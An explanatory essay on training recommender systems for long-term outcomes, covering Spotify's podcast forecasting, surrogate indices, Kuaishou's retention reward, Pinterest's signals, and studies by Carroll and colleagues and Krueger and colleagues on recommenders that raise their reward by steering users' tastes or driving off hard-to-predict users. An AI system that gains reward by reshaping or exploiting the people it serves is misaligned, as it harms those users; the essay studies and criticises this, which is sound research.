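The system gets data only on the shows it recommends, so if it always picked the show with the highest forecast, it might never give a promising new show a second chance. The researchers therefore combine the filter with Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for bandit problems. Before each recommendation, the algorithm draws a random number from each show's current forecast distribution and recommends the show with the highest number.

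After ten listeners, the newcomer above has a forecast of 4.7 days with a standard deviation of 1.3, while an established show has a forecast of 5.2 days with a standard deviation of 0.3. The newcomer still gets the higher draw about 35% of the time. As data arrive, its distribution narrows, and the newcomer either overtakes the established show or stops getting recommendations.

The longer 2025 paper, *Impatient Bandits*, works out how much the early data should help. It defines the Value of Progressive Feedback as the amount of information that incomplete listening records add about a show's true average reward, beyond what completed records already provide. This value depends on the shows and their listeners, not on the choice of algorithm. A company can therefore estimate it from old data and use it to compare possible early signals before building anything.

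The paper then proves a bound on regret, measured here as the average reward lost per user. Apart from a small rounding term, it has this form:

regret on a given day ≤ e^(−value of progressive feedback) × bound on regret when waiting for complete outcomes

The right-hand factor grows with the number of shows to choose from and shrinks as more users complete their 60 days. If early listening carries no information, the value is zero, the multiplier is 1, and the guarantee is the same as for an algorithm that waits for complete outcomes. Such an algorithm learns nothing until the first of these arrive, no matter how many people it serves in the first two months. If early listening reveals everything, the algorithm performs as if there were no delay.

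In the paper's model, the multiplier is also the standard deviation of the forecast with the early data divided by the standard deviation without them. If eight days of data explain half the variance between shows, the multiplier is √0.5, or about 0.71. If a month explains 95%, it is √0.05, or about 0.22. With plenty of listeners, the guaranteed limit on regret would be nearly 80% lower after a month, before anyone has completed the 60 days. The proof assumes a correct prior and normally distributed outcomes. On any given day a person either listens or doesn't, so the second assumption is false for single listeners, but it is reasonable for averages over many.

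### Against a quick proxy and a long wait

To compare the approaches, the researchers simulated a recommender using 8.77 million real listening records. They learned the prior from 200 shows released in late 2021 and ran the algorithms on 200 released in early 2022. Whenever an algorithm picked a show, the simulation drew the record of someone who had discovered that show and revealed the record one day at a time.

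In the 2023 experiments, the algorithm that waited for complete outcomes did badly for two months because it had no complete outcomes to learn from. The one that used next-day returns did as well as the filter for about a month. It then stopped improving because it had settled on a few shows that were good at bringing people back the next day but worse at keeping them. The filter's results came closer to those of a hypothetical algorithm that had all 60 days of data immediately.

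Waiting for complete outcomes looks even worse when the catalogue keeps changing. The 2025 paper simulated a library of 60 shows in which a new show replaced the oldest every day, so when the first complete outcomes came in, the shows they described were about to be replaced. Over 340 days, the filter lost less than half as much reward as either alternative.

When the researchers replaced the prior they had learned from past shows with an uninformative one, the algorithm did about as badly as the one that waited. The early data are therefore useful only alongside data from older shows, which indicate what early listening usually leads to.

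Spotify then tested the filter on the "Shows you might like" row with hundreds of millions of users over two months. The control group got the stickiness model of Maystre and colleagues, with its 60-day wait, so any gain was in addition to that model's. The live version ranked shows by their average forecast and did not deliberately explore, because this was not a priority for the teams running the test. The result is therefore evidence for the filter but not for Thompson sampling.

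Both groups saw recently released shows about equally often. Per appearance on a user's screen, the filter produced nearly 30% more first listens to these shows and over 50% more listening days in the following 60 days. These figures imply that people who tried a new show played it on at least 15% more days than those who tried one in the control group. Much of the gain in listening days therefore came from more people trying the shows, although the filter had changed only the estimates of stickiness. It had moved recommendations away from the less sticky half of the new shows and towards the stickiest ones, which were perhaps also more appealing at first sight.

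Across all shows in the row, old and new, listening days per appearance rose by 7% and minutes by over 10%, while first listens fell slightly. Unlike the figures from the earlier nine-week test, these count only listening that began with a tap on the row, so some of that listening may have replaced other listening. Spotify later rolled the method out to all its users.

### When an early signal misleads

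Next-day returns and first-week listening are surrogates, like the ad-quality measures in Google's launch rule. The economist Susan Athey and her co-authors gave a standard method for using several at once, called the surrogate index. An analyst takes past users whose later outcomes are known and fits a model that predicts the later outcome *Y* from the early signals *S* and from background facts *X* that were fixed before the experiment:

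index(s, x) = expected value of *Y* among past users with S = s and X = x

In a new experiment, the analyst calculates the index for every user as soon as the early signals are available. The estimated long-run effect is the difference in the average index between the two groups.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the conditions under which this estimate is right. Assignment to the groups must be random, or at least unrelated to anything that affects the outcomes once *X* is taken into account. Then comes the surrogacy condition, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 for medical trials. If *A* is the policy a user gets, the condition is:

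*Y* is independent of *A*, given *S* and *X*

Once the early signals and background facts are known, knowing which policy the user had must not help predict the later outcome. The last condition, comparability, is that the same early signals lead to the same later outcomes in the new experiment as in the past data.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies the conditions to subscriber discounts. Surrogacy holds there if a discount affects whether people stay only by changing things the company sees early on, such as how much they read and pay. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as requirements that the link between early and late outcomes, which a new policy can break, stay the same between two policies or between old experiments and a new one.

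Suppose that under the old policy, 30% of the people who try a podcast return the next day. Those who return listen on 8 days in total and the others on 2, so the average is 0.30 × 8 + 0.70 × 2 = 3.8 days. The app then starts sending everyone a notification the morning after they try a podcast, and 50% return. An index based on next-day returns predicts an average of 0.50 × 8 + 0.50 × 2 = 5.0 days, a gain of 1.2.

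But the additional 20% came back because of a notification. They play one more episode and stop after a total of 3 listening days. The true average is 0.30 × 8 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.50 × 2 = 4.0 days, a gain of only 0.2. Surrogacy has failed, because people who return the next day average 8 listening days under the old policy and 6 under the new one. If the notifications also irritated people enough to reduce every listener's total by half a day, the true average would be 3.5, which is worse than before, while the index would still show a large gain. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

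Shows may not be comparable even without a trick like the notification. A six-part daily serial may get the same listening in its first week as a daily news show, but then it ends, so a prior learned from news shows would badly overrate it.

Estimates can also be wrong even when the early signals capture every route by which the policy works. People with plenty of free time listen more both this week and next month, so early and late listening are correlated in past data partly because of free time. A policy that raises this week's listening doesn't give anyone more free time, so an index fitted to such data will overestimate the policy's effect on later listening. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how hidden common causes of this kind lead to overestimates and can even produce the paradox.

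Some effects do reverse over time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on published cases and a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. In one case, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual safeguards against low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group.

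The workshop participants still thought such reversals were rare, and suspected that published work exaggerates them because they make good stories. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that in 95% of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Sigerson and colleagues also report that an elaborate index often does little better than the early value of the measure the company cares about. These findings are reassuring about ordinary product changes, but a two-month comparison would miss a reversal that takes as long as Facebook's may have taken.

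It is less reassuring about using surrogates for training than for A/B tests. An A/B test uses a surrogate to judge one change that somebody made for other reasons. But a recommender that ranks 200 shows by a surrogate will tend to pick shows whose surrogate scores are too high, as Goodhart's law suggests. This would help explain why the algorithm that used next-day returns got stuck.

Surrogates learned from experiments are safer than those learned from watching users, because random assignment removes the influence of factors such as free time. *Many Hands Make Light Work* compares average effects across experiments, which relaxes the surrogacy and comparability conditions. But each experiment then counts as one data point, as it did for Google, so the method needs at least as many past experiments as there are early measurements, and usually far more. Sigerson and colleagues note that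 few platforms have run enough long experiments for this.

Spotify is protected in a different way, because its forecasts stand in for an outcome that arrives within 60 days, and the real listening counts then replace them. If a new show does well for a week and collapses, the filter will overrate it for a while and then correct the estimate. However, this process corrects only errors in predicting the 60-day outcome. A recommended show that holds someone's attention for two months and then puts them off podcasts still counts as a success in the stickiness model.

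## Kuaishou's short-video feed and the time until users return

Spotify's researchers assumed that people leave the app at a fixed rate, whatever it recommends. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, dropped that assumption and trained its feed to bring people back sooner. YouTube had already dealt with a more basic obstacle to long-run training, which is that a feed displays several items at once. Choosing ten videos from 300 candidates allows more than 10¹⁸ different pages, so no system could learn a separate long-run value for each. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, made the problem manageable with a method called SlateQ. They assumed that a user picks at most one video from a page, and that what happens next depends only on that video and not on the others displayed beside it. It follows that:

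value of a page = sum over its videos of (chance that the user picks the video × long-run value if they do)

Picking nothing counts as an option. Suppose a user picks video A with probability 0.3, video B with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.5, and these choices lead to 10, 25 and 4 minutes of viewing in the long run. The page is worth 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 minutes. YouTube already had a model that predicted clicks, so it only had to learn the values of single videos. In a three-week live test, users who got pages chosen this way watched more per session than users of the existing system, which aimed at immediate engagement. The method counted return visits only through the viewing time they added.

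### Return time as a reward

Kuaishou trains its recommender with a reward based directly on users' return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, called Reinforcement Learning for User Retention (RLUR).

Whenever the app needs more videos, it sends a request and receives six videos. A session consists of all the requests between a user opening the app and leaving it. The researchers treat each request as one step of a Markov decision process. The state includes the user's age, gender and location, their reactions to the videos from the last three requests, and the candidate videos.

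Eight existing models predict how the user would react to each candidate video, such as how long they would watch and whether they would like it, comment or follow its creator. RLUR's action is a set of eight weights between 0 and 4, one for each model. The app multiplies each prediction by its weight, adds up the results and shows the six videos with the highest totals. These weights determine how much a likely comment counts relative to a likely long view for that user at that moment, and setting them is a far smaller choice than picking six videos directly.

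The reward is the time from the last request of one session to the first request of the next. Unlike a click, it is something to minimise. If T₁ is the wait after the current session, T₂ the wait after the next and so on, the aim is to make this total as small as possible:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

Kuaishou set the discount factor γ at 0.95 but applied it only between sessions. If it had discounted at every request, the time until the user returned would have counted for only about 8% of its full value at the start of a 50-request session.

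Two neural networks are trained together. The critic estimates the total waiting time to expect after a given choice of weights. After each request, training moves this estimate towards the sum of the wait just observed, which is zero in mid-session, and the critic's estimate for the next request. Over many updates, the estimates for earlier requests come to reflect the wait at the end of the session. The actor chooses the weights, and training adjusts it towards choices with lower estimated waits.

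### Uncertainty, bias and delay

Return times are noisy, so Cai and colleagues divide each actual wait by a predicted one. To make the prediction, they choose a cutoff that 60% of waits fall below and train a model to estimate a user's chance of staying away longer. If the cutoff is 10 hours and that chance is 20%, the user's average wait must be at least 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours. The researchers use this lower bound as the prediction.

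If this user comes back after 6 hours, the normalised wait is 6/2 = 3, a poor result. For a user with an 80% chance of staying away past the cutoff, the predicted wait is 8 hours, so the same 6-hour wait scores 0.75, which is better than expected. Scores are capped at 3 so that a few very long absences don't dominate the training, but this means that absences of six hours and six weeks count the same for the first user.

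Very active users return quickly whatever they see and could dominate what the system learns. To address this bias, the researchers trained one policy for highly active users and another for the rest.

The remaining difficulty is that only the last request of a session has a return time, so most requests get no direct feedback. The researchers therefore added a second critic that estimates future immediate rewards, calculated as seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. This critic also adds a bonus for unfamiliar situations, to encourage exploration. The actor's training weights the two critics equally, at 1.0 each. RLUR therefore rewards the policy for keeping people watching now as well as for reducing return time.

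Delay causes another problem during training, because the policy may have changed a good deal by the time a user returns, hours or days after the recommendations. Cai and colleagues added a correction intended to reduce the influence of records that no longer resemble what the current policy would do. They found training too unstable for live use without a correction of this kind.

### What Kuaishou gained

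The researchers first tested RLUR on a simulator that they built from a public set of Kuaishou logs. The simulator predicts how users will react to videos, when they will leave and on which of the next ten days they will return. The baselines included the cross-entropy method (CEM), which tries many sets of weights, keeps the best and searches near them, and TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

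| Method | Average days until return | Users returning the next day |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 59.2% |
| Return-time reward alone, next wait only | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| Return-time reward alone, later waits included | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 61.8% |

Full RLUR brought simulated users back about three and a half hours sooner than CEM did. Counting users' later waits between sessions also helped, which is some evidence that one session's recommendations affect more than the next return.

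In the live test, Cai and colleagues randomly split Kuaishou's users between RLUR and CEM and followed them for more than 100 days. By the end, RLUR's users opened the app 0.450% more often than CEM's, and RLUR's group had 0.2% more daily users. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher. According to the paper, changes on such platforms are statistically significant if they are at least about 0.1% for daily users and 0.01% for retention.

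These percentages are small for any one person. Someone who opens the app five times a day would open it about eight more times a year. If 8,000 of every 10,000 users normally come back the next day, about 8,004 would under RLUR. But a service with 300 million daily users would have 600,000 more on an average day.

In the simulator, next-day retention rose by 5.3% in relative terms, about a hundred times the live gain, so the simulation was a poor guide to the size of the effect. The simulated users may have responded to recommendations much more than real people do, and a policy trained in a simulator can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors. The CEM baseline may also have been stronger in the live test than in the simulator.

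Most of the gain in the live test also came late. The measures rose slowly for 80 days and then sharply until about day 100, and the paper doesn't explain the jump. The test compared two complete systems, so it can't separate the effect of the return-time reward from that of choosing weights for each user and request.

Kuaishou has since applied reinforcement learning to the relationship between viewers and creators. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender trained with rewards for clicks, substantial views, follows and gifts. The paper reports higher "user satisfaction" and higher profits, although all four rewards are based on viewers' actions rather than their stated opinions.

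### Pinterest's search for early signs of return

Pinterest also wanted more return visits but avoided full reinforcement learning. According to Wang and colleagues, that approach needs a great deal of data, has to handle an enormous number of possible actions, and depends on rewards that may not carry over from the home feed to search or notifications. In their July 2026 framework, they instead looked for early user behaviors that predict lasting use and added these to Pinterest's existing ranking models.

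The researchers selected people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and recorded everything those people did on a single later day. A person counted as a success if they then used Pinterest on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, which about 4% did. The researchers combined 174 measures of behaviour, such as saves, clicks and searches, into about a thousand candidate measures. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict who would succeed.

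The results depended heavily on how the researchers scaled the measures. Suppose a woman usually scrolls past 100 images and clicks on 5, but one day she scrolls past 400 and clicks on 12. Her clicks have more than doubled, but her click rate has dropped from 5% to 3%. Clicking was associated with later success when the researchers compared behaviour with each person's past totals, but with failure when they compared rates per image seen. Brief contact with many different topics showed the same reversal, which suggests that both measures mostly reflected how much people scrolled.

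Saving images, moving from one image to related ones, and engaging closely with varied content all predicted success on either scale. Users who had just opened and saved an image from the home feed went on to view another 7.8 pages of content on average, compared with 4.45 for users who had only arrived at the feed.

The model was only modestly accurate. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals are also surrogates learned from observing users, and they have the same weaknesses as Spotify's. Wang and colleagues used the screening only to decide what to test on live users.

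### Three rewards, tested on the live site

The first reward is for deeper sessions. It credits a recommended image for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, and the sooner they follow, the more they count.

The second penalizes images that people open and quickly abandon without doing anything useful afterwards. This penalty initially reduced retention among less active users, until the researchers shortened the time limit for that group. The third rewards new interests, meaning images that the user engages with and that are sufficiently unlike every group of interests in their history. These examples counted double in training.

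For the first two rewards, the ranking model learns to predict the outcome from logs of what users did next, just as it learns to predict clicks. Pinterest then adds these predictions to the ranking score, with weights chosen to keep immediate engagement about level. RLUR's critic has to base its estimates on other estimates to reach beyond the current session. Pinterest's labels come from recorded behaviour, usually during the rest of the same day, which makes training simpler and more stable but the horizon much shorter. Pinterest uses retention to help choose the rewards and judge the A/B tests, but doesn't train the model on visits a week later.

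The home-feed experiments covered 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. The main measure was the number of "successful sessions", in which the user took at least one action, such as saving, searching, opening an image or clicking through to another site.

| Reward added to the home feed | Successful sessions, more active users | Successful sessions, less active users | Time spent, more active users | Time spent, less active users |
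|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for quick exits | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

The reward for deeper sessions helped less active users most, and across all users it added about one successful session for every 280. With the new-interests reward, the share of weekly users who pursued two or more interests rose by 0.18%. Wang and colleagues then added deeper-session rewards to the site's search and notifications. The share of searches that led to a meaningful action rose by 0.25%, and the notifications reward raised the number of weekly users by 0.11%.

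A session counts as "successful" even if someone searches three times, finds nothing and gives up. The evidence for the penalty on quick exits is stronger than the session count alone would provide, because people also hid and reported fewer images. Hides and reports are among the few measures in either company's tests that record a user's displeasure.

### Whether return visits show benefit

Cai and colleagues write that retention "reflects user satisfaction", but people can also return out of habit or compulsion, or because their friends and favourite creators are nowhere else. A man who watches Kuaishou for one hour every evening goes 23 hours between sessions. If he starts checking the app twelve times a day for five minutes instead, his total viewing time stays the same, but the average gap falls to under two hours. This is a large improvement on RLUR's measure, even though he may well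 find himself unable to concentrate at work.

Dividing by the predicted wait takes away the advantage of users who already check constantly, but the system can still improve its score by turning an occasional user into a constant one, so it still has an incentive to change its users. The live results are consistent with this. App openings rose more than twice as much as the number of daily users, so much of the gain probably came from people opening the app more often on days when they would have used it anyway.

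*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that users' behaviour alone can't show that a feed is good for them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, convened 16 researchers and former industry staff to write the report. It compares a feed to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and keeps refilling it. The guest may be trying to eat less, and the host has wrongly assumed that someone who eats on impulse wants more.

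The group defines long-term value by what users want when they stop and think, so it prefers deliberate signals, such as settings and survey answers, to effortless ones like clicks. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a two-page statement of the argument, argues that a company claiming to provide long-term value needs evidence of desires that users, or a representative sample of them, have expressed. Widespread regret or loss of self-control would count against the claim.

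Some evidence suggests that people use apps and engage with content they don't approve of. Moehring and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they later say they don't like it. They also cite a 2024 Harris Poll in which almost half of Generation Z users reportedly regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat. But people can regret that an app exists without regretting their own use of it. A student, for example, may wish that nobody had TikTok and still be better off with it while all her classmates use it.

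Platforms reply that people leave services that don't benefit them. Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher who was also a member of the Georgetown group, makes a version of this argument in a Tech Policy Press interview, *ranking content on signals other than user engagement*. He says that someone who keeps returning to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. He adds that people spend more time on what matters to them, and that ranking by engagement often makes a better product.

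The reply has some force, since Pandora gradually lost listeners as the number of ads rose. *Better Feeds* itself lists long-term retention as a "clear" signal, along with survey answers, and classes clicks and viewing time as ambiguous. Including retention is in some tension with the demand for expressed wishes.

However, the argument concerns people who stay for years, while RLUR trains on waits of hours or days. A person can stop one evening's scrolling from becoming a ten-year habit, but has much less chance to reconsider before next picking up the phone. Staying also shows at most that using a service is better than leaving it. Two versions of a feed might both keep a user for a decade, even if one suits her far better.

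### Comparing what people do with what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, made that comparison with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

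People rated engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than recent ones overall, but 0.18 lower when the tweets were political. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random engagement-ranked tweet would be rated above a random recent one about 52 times in 100 overall, and about 45 times in 100 when both were political. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. That extra time was therefore a poor guide to how people felt about the political tweets, although for tweets in general the ranking also raised ratings slightly.

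The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side, by 0.24. Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person rated highest. It contained less anger and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side. Following people's stated wishes can therefore give them a more flattering picture of their own politics, which they may like without benefiting from it. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

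These ratings are deliberate but immediate. Nobody asked the participants a month later whether they were glad of the time they had spent on Twitter. Longer experiments come closer to measuring this. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, or reliable news.

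Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. For comparison, this gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, but their well-being didn't measurably change.

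On X, people spent more time on a feed, but there was no sign that they liked it better. This evidence is weak because the researchers combined the survey answers from all three platforms, and people may have enjoyed X more and Facebook less. The result is also awkward for critics of engagement ranking. Users of the normal feeds, which rely heavily on predicted engagement, gave slightly better reports than users of alternatives that researchers had designed to be good for users or society.

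Neither experiment measured return visits, so neither tests Kuaishou's reward directly. Moehring and colleagues propose a method that could test it. Platforms would keep holdout groups, like Facebook's users without ads, for at least 12 months, publish the results and let outsiders audit them, with independent surveys of regret as a check. After a year, RLUR's users should report no more regret than users of the old feed if they return because they value the app, but regret should rise along with the visits if RLUR makes them check it compulsively.

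## A simulated recommender that changes what its users want

Kuaishou's training rewards anything that shortens the time until a user's next visit, which may include changing what the user wants. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a recommender can get better results by making its users more predictable, without getting better at serving their original tastes.

### Why steering can pay

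Suppose a news site has a reader who likes a bit of everything. If the site shows her a mix of stories, it gets 0.5 clicks per visit. If it shows her only crime stories, it gets just 0.3 clicks per visit for the first three visits, but after that she has developed a taste for them and clicks 0.9 times per visit.

| Visits counted | Clicks from serving her mixed tastes | Clicks from steering her to crime stories |
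|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Truly myopic training would never choose the crime stories, because they score lower on the first visit, but training that counts five or more visits would. If training instead discounts future visits by a factor γ, with no cutoff, it favours steering once γ exceeds about 0.69. In the earlier two-item example, γ had to exceed 0.91 before training properly counted the loss of users driven away by item A, and any such value would also favour steering this reader. The numbers are invented, but they show that a horizon long enough to reward keeping users can also reward changing what they want.

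Some tastes lead to more engagement than others. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain that a site may have more content to suit those tastes, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. A reward based on engagement doesn't penalize changing a user's tastes, so a system could completely overwrite them and still score well as long as the person kept clicking.

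Researchers say that such a system has an incentive to change users' preferences. They mean only that doing so would raise its reward, and the system may or may not learn to do this in training.

### Predicting a shift before launch

Carroll and colleagues wanted designers to be able to estimate how a policy would shift users' preferences before any real person used it. They started with logs that every platform has, which record each list of items a user saw (a slate) and the item the user picked. The logs don't record preferences, so the researchers trained a user-response model to infer them.

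The model has two parts. A neural network reads a user's history and gives a probability for each set of tastes the user might now have. A fixed formula, the choice model, then turns tastes into picks. Together they predict the next pick:

P(pick | history, slate) = sum over possible tastes of P(tastes | history) × P(pick | tastes, slate)

Suppose the network gives a 60% chance that a man mainly likes politics and a 40% chance that he mainly likes sport. A politics fan would choose the political story from the next slate 80% of the time, and a sports fan 30% of the time. The model therefore predicts a political pick with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Training adjusts the network to make the logged picks as probable as possible. Since people's picks change after they see certain slates, the network also learns how slates change tastes. The researchers have to assume the choice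 model, because they see no practical way to learn from picks alone both how people choose and how their tastes change.

To test a new policy, the researchers let it choose a slate for a simulated user, draw the user's pick from the model's prediction, add the slate and the pick to the user's history, and repeat. Averaging many runs shows how the policy is likely to change users' tastes. The method works best if the logs come from varied policies.

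Earlier recommendation policies may already have changed existing users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to infer a user's initial tastes from their later choices. They trained a third model to predict how those tastes would have developed under a different policy from the start.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

The researchers chose some shifts they were willing to trust, which they called safe shifts, and treated any large departure from these as a warning. They did not try to define good and bad shifts.

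The researchers used two baselines. One is the user's initial tastes, so any change counts as a departure, a choice they call "very crude". The other is the natural shift, or how a user's tastes would develop without a recommender's influence. Ideally, this would be the path of somebody who could see and weigh all the available content. Since nobody can do that, they used the path of a user who gets random slates.

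To measure how far a policy departs from a baseline, they take the items the user picked under the policy and value them twice:

distance = sum over visits of (value of the picks by current tastes − value of the same picks by safe tastes)

In the example, the reader clicks 7.2 times over ten visits when the site steers her toward crime stories. With her original tastes, she would have clicked on the same stories 0.3 times per visit, or 3.0 times in total, so the distance is 7.2 − 3.0 = 4.2. If the site instead shows her stories that match her mixed tastes, the distance is 0.

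In training, the researchers subtract a multiple of each distance from the reward. After some rearranging, the policy maximises:

score = value by current tastes + w₁ × value by initial tastes + w₂ × value by natural tastes

The weights w₁ and w₂ determine whether the penalty is strong enough to make steering score lower than serving mixed tastes. With the initial tastes as the only baseline and w₁ = 1, steering scores 7.2 + 3.0 = 10.2, slightly more than the 5.0 + 5.0 = 10.0 for serving mixed tastes. If the reader's tastes would not have changed naturally, adding the second baseline with w₂ = 1 raises the score for steering to 13.2 and the score for serving mixed tastes to 15.0. Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight.

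### The simulated users

Nobody can look up a real person's true preferences, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users. In the simulation, every taste and item is a direction on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste. A perfect match is worth 1, an item at right angles to the user's taste is worth 0, and an opposite item is worth −1.

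The users' tastes start around 130°. Based on a model from economics, the simulation has users drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect future slates to resemble the latest one. The researchers also made users choose less randomly when their tastes are near 80°, and least randomly near 270°. A recommender can get more engagement from these users because it can match them more reliably. But 270° is far from where users start, and a user at 130° would value an item at 270° at −0.77.

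Carroll and colleagues compared myopic training with reinforcement learning at a discount factor of 0.99, each with and without the penalty. Under random slates, users drifted towards 80°. Without the penalty, the myopic policy pulled users in the opposite direction, and reinforcement learning pulled them that way much more strongly, concentrating them in one small region. The table gives the value of ten visits, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

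| Policy | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but the items users picked had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. With the penalty, reinforcement learning got the highest sum, but it was trained to maximise that sum, so the result mainly confirms that the optimisation worked.

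The penalty reduces engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The penalised policy also gets less engagement than the unpenalised myopic one. A company that earns money from clicks would have a strong reason to weaken the penalty.

For the results in the table, training and scoring used the true rules for how the simulated users' tastes change. A company would have to use a learned user-response model for both, so the researchers also tested one trained on 7,500 logged histories of ten visits each. Penalised reinforcement learning did almost as well as before, with a true sum of 15.52.

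The model was less reliable on the unpenalised policy. It estimated that policy's sum at 7.17 (the true figure was 3.36) and its value by natural tastes at 1.48 (the true figure was −1.83). It still ranked the two policies correctly, which is enough for choosing between them. But its largest errors made the policy that designers would most need to catch look better than it was.

### What the simulation builds in

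These results can't show how often real recommenders steer people, because Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation to reward steering. The simulated users also can't close the app or decline to pick anything. Their tastes respond only to what they expect the feed to offer, whereas a real reader may become interested in crime because of a burglary next door.

The test favoured the user-response model in other ways too. In half of the logged histories, users got the random recommender's slates 80% of the time, so the model had plenty of data resembling the natural baseline it later had to predict. It also had the correct choice model. Its predictions remained good when the researchers made the choice model somewhat wrong, but got worse when they made it more wrong.

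The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is users' initial tastes, a reader who learns to enjoy foreign news counts as manipulated. Random slates allow for change, but they reflect a catalogue that isn't neutral. If 70% of a site's stories are about crime, random slates may give people a taste for crime stories, and the penalty would count that taste as natural. Carroll and colleagues concede that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty will also discourage some harmless policies.

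### Hidden incentives in myopic training

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that myopic training can fail to prevent steering, even though the benefits of steering come only later. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. A recommender can cause one by changing its users' interests or by driving away the users it predicts badly. Either can raise its accuracy without making it better at predicting.

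They call an incentive hidden if the learner would not find the rewarded behaviour even with unlimited training. Myopic training is supposed to hide the incentive to change users. To check whether it does, they used a small game in which a learner repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting, and its reward also depends on its previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
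|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately, but it lowers the next reward by 1. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts, so training should produce defection, and ordinary training nearly always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5, so the copying favoured cooperators even though each learner was trained only on immediate rewards.

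The safeguard sometimes failed even without copying. In three of five runs of Q-learning, which estimates the Q-function from experience, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time with a discount factor of 0. A learner that mostly repeats its last action usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Cooperation can then look as good as defection, although defecting would earn more at every step.

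A company could set up this kind of selection by accident. It might train several myopic recommenders, give each its own group of users, and every few months keep the one with the best click rate. A version that has made its users more predictable would have an advantage, even though nobody trained it to do that.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users narrowed sooner. The researchers had programmed the simulated users to become more interested in any topic they saw. The simulation is therefore evidence that population-based training can increase such shifts, but it doesn't test whether real readers respond this way.

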